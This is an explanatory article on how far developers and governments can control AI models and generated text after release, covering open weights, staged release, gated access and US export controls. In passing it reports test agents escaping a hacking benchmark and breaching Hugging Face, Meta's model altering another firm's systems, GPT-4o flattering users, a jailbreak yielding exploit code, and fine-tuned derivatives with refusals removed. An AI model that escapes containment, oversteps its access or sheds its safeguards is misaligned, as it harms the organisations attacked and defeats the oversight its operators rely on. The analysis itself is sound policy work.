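# Controls on releasing AI models and AI-generated content, and what remains of them after publication

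## What a developer can no longer do once weights or text are public

Controls on AI release are the rules and technical measures through which developers and governments try to decide who gets an AI model, what people do with it, and whether readers can tell that a model wrote a text. They include account checks, safeguards trained into a model, licences, the policies of download sites, disclosure laws and watermarks. Each depends on somebody who can act, such as the company that runs the model, the website that stores it or the person who accepted a contract. Once a developer puts a model online for anyone to download, the people who can act change, and most of the measures the developer could have used before no longer affect the copies people download.

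### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A language model stores what it learns in training as a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a program turns the user's prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into text, one fragment at a time. Free programs can do this for many different models, so anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

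Some published models can run on a home computer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models. The smaller has 20.9 billion weights in a file of 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger has 116.8 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of processors for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, even when the model is compressed. The paper distinguishes release, meaning that a model is available, from access, meaning that people have the hardware, skill and software to use it. The cost keeps some people from using a published model, although many of them can rent the hardware instead of buying it.

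A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Users send it requests through an app, or from their own software through a programming interface (API), and receive answers but never the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says. Intermediate arrangements include staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels from fully closed to fully open, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-level version. The step from API access to download matters most for control after publication, because other people then hold copies of the weights. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Most developers of downloadable models don't release their training data or training code,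 and some, like Meta with Llama, attach restrictive licences.

People who download a model often change it, producing a derivative model. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a comparatively small set of examples; a law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Other ways are merging the weights of several models, quantization (storing each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file) and pruning (removing some weights). *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined a snapshot of 2.14 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, and found just over a million links between a model and one derived from it.

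### The powers of a host

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, and argues that the developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The table compares the two situations.

| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Watch use | The host can log requests and look for signs of abuse | Only the person running the copy sees the requests |
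| Limit use | The host can cap how much each user generates | Hardware and electricity set the only cap |
| Refuse use | Filters can block prompts and answers in transit | The user can leave the filters out; refusals trained into the weights remain until someone removes them |
| Update safeguards | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Investigate abuse | The host can trace a request to an account | The developer has no records to search |
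| Close accounts | A banned user loses that route to the model | The user needs no account |
| Withdraw the model | The host stops running it | Existing copies go on working |

OpenAI acknowledges in its own document for the gpt-oss models that attackers could fine-tune them after release and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

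A host's control over how its model is used is also incomplete. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that developers of closed models can block malicious users "in theory", and the qualification is fair. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards where the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, and that providers see little of what customers do with the answers. But a host that discovers a problem can still act on it, unlike a developer that has released the weights.

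The powers in the table pass to whoever runs the copy. A company that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it can log, limit and ban its customers like any other host, but the original developer cannot do the same to that company. Somebody who runs the model at home for private use is both host and user, so nobody else can monitor that use or refuse a request.

### Why weights can be opened later but not closed again

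A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but as Tse and colleagues point out, it cannot make published weights private again. Every download is a complete working copy that needs no contact with its source, so recalling a model would mean finding and deleting every copy on other people's computers. Leaked weights are as hard to recall as those released deliberately.

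Withdrawing a published model reduces the number of people who use it but does not restore the developer's control over those who still do. Bengio and colleagues judge that when a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub removes a model, many casual users with bad intentions will not get it, but motivated people can find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what a developer does before release matters more when it cannot correct the release afterwards. A developer in doubt has a reason to wait, since it can still decide later whether to release the model.

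Waiting to publish weights also delays their benefits, some of which depend on the release being permanent. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep sensitive records off other companies' servers, and no supplier can alter the model or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues add that people with little money can build on models they couldn't afford to train, for example by adapting one to a minority language. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier of its time. Tse and colleagues, whose framework was produced jointly by a safety organisation and a Chinese model developer, also list as benefits competition among suppliers and the use of open models to defend against cyberattacks.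 Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable systems, but they accept most of these benefits and want weaker models to stay open.

### Giving access, publishing weights, publishing text

Debates about release often conflate three acts: giving access to a hosted model, publishing its weights, and publishing text it wrote. Users of a hosted model get answers on the host's conditions. Anyone with the weights can produce as many answers as they like and modify the model however they like. Publishing text gives readers only the text, which remains usable without the model. A company can therefore keep its weights private while its model's writing spreads across the web. Banning a user stops new requests but doesn't remove what the user has already copied.

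Text is harder to restrict than weights, mainly because its source is easy to replace. A person who wants an ordinary news article can get one from any capable model, hosted or downloaded, or write it by hand. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The marginal risk of one more model that can write a plausible local news story is close to zero, so blocking that model would hardly affect how many such stories appear.

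Plain text also carries little trace of its origin. A publisher can copy the words into a new document without the old file's metadata. Governments could require developers to build a hidden watermark into the wording itself, but the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this requirement as unenforceable for open language models, because developers have no watermark that users cannot remove.

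Generated text has become common in places where readers may not expect it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit of 186,000 online articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local outlets. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found that 94% of the publishers had disclosed nothing about AI. The 9% is an estimate because it depends on the detector's accuracy. Even a correct result does not show which model wrote the article or whose terms or safeguards applied.

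### The example case

In a hypothetical case, a small lab publishes the weights of a language model that watermarks its text with a statistical pattern in its word choices, which readers do not notice but a detector can find. The lab's licence bans political text that does not disclose to readers that AI wrote it. A re-uploader unknown to the lab downloads the model, fine-tunes it to write like a local newspaper, and uploads the result without the licence. A publisher, also unknown to the lab, finds this copy, uses it to write a local news article about a council election, and puts the article on a website without mentioning AI.

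Models derived from a released model often no longer display its licence restrictions. Xu and colleagues looked for public signs of ethical restrictions in models derived from ones that carried them, and found that the share still showing such signs halved with every 1.31 steps of derivation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, likewise found licences drifting from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" terms, which require derivatives to stay under the same open licence. Both findings concern the terms a later user can see, and whether the original terms still bind that user is a separate legal question.

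The publisher's step has a real counterpart on a larger scale. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security firm Recorded Future, describes a Russian covert influence network that had set up more than 300 websites that year, many posing as local news outlets. According to the firm, the operators probably generated articles on their own servers with "uncensored" derivatives of Llama 3, which other people had modified to remove refusals and shared online. The evidence for private servers is fairly strong, because in a television interview the network's presumed operator showed a script that starts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. The firm is less sure which derivatives the network used, since it inferred them from a date in one article's model-generated text and from the popularity of two candidates. The operators helped expose the network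 by carelessly leaving model-generated comments about the rewriting task in published stories.

### What each control acts on

Access rules and trained-in safeguards act on the model. An access rule is a condition that a developer or government sets on who may use or receive a model. In the example case, it no longer has any effect once the lab lets everyone download the model. Safeguards in the weights are copied with them, although fine-tuning can weaken or remove these safeguards.

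Licences and output terms (contract clauses on what a user may do with generated text) bind only the people who agreed to them. The person who re-uploaded the model could read the lab's licence when he downloaded it, but the publisher of the AI-written article never saw it. A law requiring disclosure can bind the publisher without any agreement, provided that an authority can establish who published the article and that AI wrote it.

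Other controls apply where people store and run copies. A site that hosts weights for download can delete the re-uploaded model, and a cloud provider can refuse to run it on the computers it rents out. Neither can control a copy on the publisher's own machine.

Watermarks, signed metadata (a digitally signed record of origin) and visible labels mark the content itself. A reader can check for them without help from the lab, the re-uploader or the hosting site, if the mark is still there and a suitable detector is available. In the example case, the mark's survival depends on the re-uploader and the publisher, who have no particular reason to preserve it. The re-uploader's fine-tuning may have erased the watermark by accident, and the publisher may have rewritten half the article before posting it.

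## Hosted access and staged release

A developer with doubts about a model can widen access to it gradually. It might first host the model on its own computers for a few outside organisations, then open the service to the public, and only later decide whether to release the weights. Each stage postpones the release of the weights, the one step the developer cannot reverse. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to test the model or to repair the systems it could attack.

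### From closed use to open weights

| Step | Who can use the model | What the provider sees | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed use | The developer's own staff and software | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Each partner's requests | Any partner's access |
| Monitored public access | Anyone who opens an account | Requests, tied to an account | Accounts, features or the whole service |
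| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train their own versions on the provider's machines | Training data as well as requests | The customer's version, along with the account |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, who receive the file | Who applied, but not what they do with the file | Access to later versions only |
| Open weights | Anyone | Download counts | Nothing that people already have |

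When a provider hosts a model, including for fine-tuning, the weights stay on the provider's machines and it can end anyone's access. Gated download gives approved users their own copy of the weights, so the provider can no longer cut off their access.

Closed use limits who can instruct a model, but the model can still do damage. In summer 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from ExploitGym, an environment for measuring hacking skill, and breached Hugging Face's systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

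With hosted fine-tuning, customers supply their own examples and control the training, while the provider keeps the resulting weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells such a service, called Tinker. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that this arrangement captures most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompting alone, but the provider can still monitor customers, keep filters running and revoke access.

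When researchers study a model's inner workings on the provider's computers, the provider can end their access to the weights. If it sends them a copy of the weights instead, it has no more control over the researchers than over anyone else approved to download the model.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI at first published only a smaller version, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

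OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with research partners who studied misuse and ways to detect generated text.

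In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is hard to interpret, because the model may have been too weak to help propagandists much, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI could not watch what people did with downloaded copies. The delay was also shorter in practice than OpenAI's timetable suggests, because two graduate students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight replica in August.

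False local news stories were among the harms people worried about in 2019. So many models can now write them that if the small lab in the example case staged its release, people would have little new to prepare for.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend software, to give them time to fix flaws before any wider release. The programme was called Project Glasswing. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human guidance.

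*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. It also reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The plan resembles an established practice in computer security, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Once users have installed the fix, attackers can't exploit that flaw whichever model they have, so the benefit lasts after the restriction ends. But the figure of 10,000 is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, not flaws repaired.

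Anthropic later widened access without publishing weights. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Because Anthropic hosts both models, it can still tighten those safeguards or withdraw a model.

### Widening access as the evidence allows

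Thinking Machines published its plan for staged release on 31 July 2026. A release might begin with a limited group using the hosted model, widen to monitored public access and eventually reach open weights. During these stages, vetted defenders would get fine-tuning access to build detection tools, and vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internals. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company does not promise that every model will reach open weights.

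Defenders learn by working with capable models, but, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, each expansion of access under the plan also admits more people who might misuse them. Moving slowly has a drawback too, because lessons about one model may be out of date by the time the next arrives.

Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the company made a decision out of caution or for commercial reasons, and it has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning. It says it will publish access criteria and stop conditions later.

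It released the weights of its own Inkling models after tests suggested that they added little to the risk from existing open-weight models. One of the tests used versions fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. Comparison with existing models is reasonable for a single release, but every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable. CFG's *Beyond the binary* (2025), a European think tank's proposal for tiered release, also criticizes voluntary staging because one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

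### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model to find software flaws and said the model had become better at this than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai promised to release the weights in two weeks, after safety evaluation and hardening. The company called this a "staged approach to release", in which selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in a statement quoted in a Wired article that traeai reposted. KIberblick reports that the weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August, but the Italian IT firm noze gives the date as 25 August.

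杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reported that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, could use the hosted version on launch day. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. The two-week delay therefore mainly withheld the ability to run GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's filters and monitoring.

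People could already do that with its predecessor. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the older model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. The scores in Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggest what the new weights added:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
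|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering known bugs | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |

The model improved modestly at triggering bugs and much more at building attacks. For two weeks, Z.ai allowed only monitored use of it.

It is unclear whether two weeks was long enough to fix the flaws that Z.ai's models had already found, which the company listed in a public ledger opened with the announcement. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that on 18 August the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Of the findings, 1,097 were ranked critical or high. Z.ai had disclosed 53 and kept 2,383 under embargo, under which the finders and the software's maintainers keep the details secret until a fix is ready. The company Clouditera Security submitted 56% of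 the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted hundreds more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models in general, so the list is not a tally for GLM-5.3 alone.

Clearing that backlog in 14 days would have meant resolving about 170 flaws a day, whereas security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a single flaw. Some of the embargoed flaws may already have been fixed, since the ledger counts disclosures rather than repairs, but it is very unlikely that most were safe to disclose by 28 August.

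Maintainers were also short of time before GLM-5.3 appeared. In April, Stanley (2026) described in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who use language models to search for flaws. He was tempted to stop keeping such reports secret, because other people with the same tools could easily find the same flaws. Coopersmith (2026), replying on the same mailing list, wrote that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree. If they are right, the embargo on those 2,383 flaws gave less protection than an embargo is meant to give.

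Users can remain exposed after maintainers publish a fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and compromised six recent releases. With $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim loaded a web page. To protect users, a delay would have to last until the fix had reached them.

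Z.ai might still have used the time to test and harden the model. A Z.ai manager said the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such an evaluation can stop a release if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Z.ai may have been willing, but it had announced the release period before it finished the evaluation.

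The stated aim of the hardening was to limit the model's use in attacks while keeping its value for defence. This is difficult because attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, judge the released model's safeguards to be weak. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

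The two-week delay probably helped a little. It let security partners start on the most serious flaws and gave Z.ai a last chance to find a reason to stop. But it was far too short for the repairs that Z.ai's own ledger implied.

### The green, yellow and red zones

Z.ai also worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on a general framework for making such decisions. The framework, by Tse and colleagues, sorts models by the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards.

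A model belongs in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even when other people remove its safeguards. The developer can then publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer uses staged or gated access, or hosts the model while evaluating a weight release. A model in the red zone has crossed a line the framework defines as unacceptable, for instance in its capacity for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer suspends release. If evaluators move a model to red after its weights are published, society has to rely on other defences.

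To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what a skilled team could get out of it by fine-tuning, and how much harm society could absorb. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, and lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They give no numerical cut-off for combining the factors, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

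Most of the difficulty lies in the yellow zone. For models in this zone, the companion framework for AI models in general relies on identity checks, filters and oversight of how customers deploy a model, and Tse and colleagues accept that a developer loses all of these when it publishes weights. It seems to follow that a developer should publish a yellow model's weights only after the model has become green, either because better safeguards have survived attempts to remove them or because society's defences have improved, and that time alone would not be enough.

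Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, so Z.ai is a co-author of a favourable account of its own conduct. They write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's post of 14 August, two weeks before the release, so it can show only what the company intended to do. They do not give the evaluation results or say which zone they would put the model in.

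According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. He may well be right, but Concordia is the framework's other co-author. The zones could still be a sensible method, but an outsider would need the test results to judge whether Z.ai followed it.

### Identity checks and trusted access

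A trusted-access programme gives approved users abilities that the provider withholds from the public. Applicants show who they are and explain their intended use, and the provider relaxes some refusals for their accounts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

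An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and it gives investigators someone to contact. It cannot predict what an approved organisation's employees will do next year, or detect whether someone is using a stolen password. There is little public evidence on how often the wrong people gain access. Anthropic's main reported result for Glasswing is a count of flaws, which does not measure how well the same checks would work on thousands of unknown applicants.

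Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one clear case. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. An identity check did not cause those refusals, but trusted-access programmes exist partly to prevent such refusals. A defender who has not enrolled before an attack may not get approval in time.

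Checks on applicants also stop restricting access once the same model is available elsewhere. Z.ai could turn an applicant away from its partner programme in mid-August, and by the end of the month that applicant could download the weights without asking. According to noze, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 by 2 September. This figure is not a count of users, since one organisation can download a file many times. Other accounts were also distributing the model. By the same date, users had downloaded compressed copies 74,544 times from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models.

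### One approved user who re-uploads the file

With gated download, a lab checks applicants' identities before giving them the weights, but it can't take the weights back. Suppose the lab in the example case had sent its weights only to approved applicants, and one of them put the file on a public website. The re-uploader, who never applied, could then download it and fine-tune it as before. If the lab sent everyone an identical file, it couldn't tell from the copy which applicant leaked it. If it found out, it could refuse that person the next version or sue for breach of contract, but the publisher's copy would still work.

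When each approved user receives the file, the risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each user independently has a probability *p* of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a hypothetical *p* of one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% with 100 users and about 63% with 1,000. On a hosted service, a wrongly approved applicant gets only one account, which the provider can close.

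Model weights shared only with selected researchers can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and people who had never applied could download them.

A gate may still be worthwhile when the group is small and its members have a lot to lose, or when even a short delay has value. It also deters casual users until the model leaks. But a lab that needs to keep a model away from particular people has to keep the weights on machines it controls. If the lab in the example case had done so, the publisher would have needed an account to request the council election story, and the lab could have closed that account. He could then have asked another model for the same article.

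## Government rules on who may receive a model

A government can order a developer not to release a model. The United States has mainly tried to do this through export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Officials designed these controls for things that one party sends to another. But users of a hosted model never receive the model itself, and a developer who posts weights online does not choose who receives them.

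### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the main US export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before sending a product abroad, a company must check whether BIS has listed it, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. If the export requires a licence, the company must apply to BIS, which can refuse. Exporters that ignore these duties can be punished.

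Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

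Published files have usually fallen outside export controls because the regulations exempt software and technology that are already public. The exemption applies to material that people can obtain and pass on without restriction. Weights on an open download page fit that description, but a file sent only to approved applicants who promise not to share it probably does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exemption with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Licensing is also hard to apply to public weights, because it relies on an exporter who can check each recipient, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on.

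### The January 2025 rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the first American export control on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country. BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's capability.

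A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each text fragment in the training data. A model with 20 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly one eightieth of the threshold. By the same estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most heavily trained open-weight models of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

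The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. Companies based in a group of allied countries could have received weights without an individual licence if they met security conditions for storing them. The bureau also warned American cloud providers to ask questions before they helped a foreign customer train a model above the threshold.

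The rule did not apply to open-weight models. BIS said this was because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a more practical reason, which is that nobody can contain a model's global distribution after publication. BIS could revise its judgement about the benefits if open models became more dangerous, but a control would still have to take effect before publication.

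BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, even if their training had exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. Under this rule, each stronger open-weight release would have freed more closed models from control, so one developer's decision to publish could have loosened the controls on its competitors.

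On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime, and that the department promised a replacement.

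The 2025 rule would not have applied to the small lab's model in the example case, because the model was well below the threshold and the lab published the weights.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including access by any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals working for the company in the United States.

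Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, explaining in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Checking the location of requests would not have been enough, because the restriction also covered foreigners in the United States.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

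Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It later reported that all eight other models it had tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the letter gave no details of the threat that outsiders could compare with the results.

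On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

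Other developers noticed that the government was now willing to intervene. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The June letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had previously taken the opposite view of remote software. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS found no export when customers used software over the internet without receiving the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

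*Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights.

Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign lab can use distillation, training another model on the answers. With enough answers, the lab can reproduce some of the original model's abilities without ever having the file. But for ordinary software, the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more than the possibility of reverse engineering.

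Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer containing attack code is itself an export, because the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. He considers the government's legal position plausible on its face, but thinks a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. The letter also named the two models and did not identify any kind of answer as controlled.

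The order's breadth is hard to defend under either theory. One provision Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet he required a licence for foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate cause of the complaint. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that national security had justified the restrictions and that they were a step towards objective standards for reviewing models.

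The critics seem to have the stronger case under the existing rules. There is much less doubt that export controls cover private weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for them, but Anthropic was not sending its weights to users.

### GLM-5.2 in the same week

Four days after the letter, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. A programmer in Canada could download GLM-5.2 but could not use Fable 5 until Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

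The comparison shows how much the government's power depended on Anthropic hosting Fable 5. One letter from Lutnick to Anthropic ended all public use of the model within hours. He could not have sent an equivalent letter to any company about GLM-5.2, since Z.ai is in China and even Z.ai could not have recalled the copies. The two models were not equally capable, so the comparison is weak evidence about which was more dangerous.

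### Review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a milder approach, calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing. But after Anthropic's experience, developers had good reason to worry about what would happen if they refused. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

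Anthropic offered to give designated officials early access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to the safeguards around them. For open weights, the officials would have to find any problem before publication.

It is uncertain whether the reviews apply to open-weight models. The government had not published its framework when Conner wrote in October, and he listed which models it covered as an open question. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that the framework apparently excluded them. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and the Little Tech Association.

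MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense, and his best example is Meta. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a testing firm made a mistake, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy asks why publishing the weights should exempt the new model from the scrutiny that a hosted model receives.

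Evaluators can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test what the model does without them, which is close to testing what a malicious user will have. This answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is weaker because the host of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning and close accounts.

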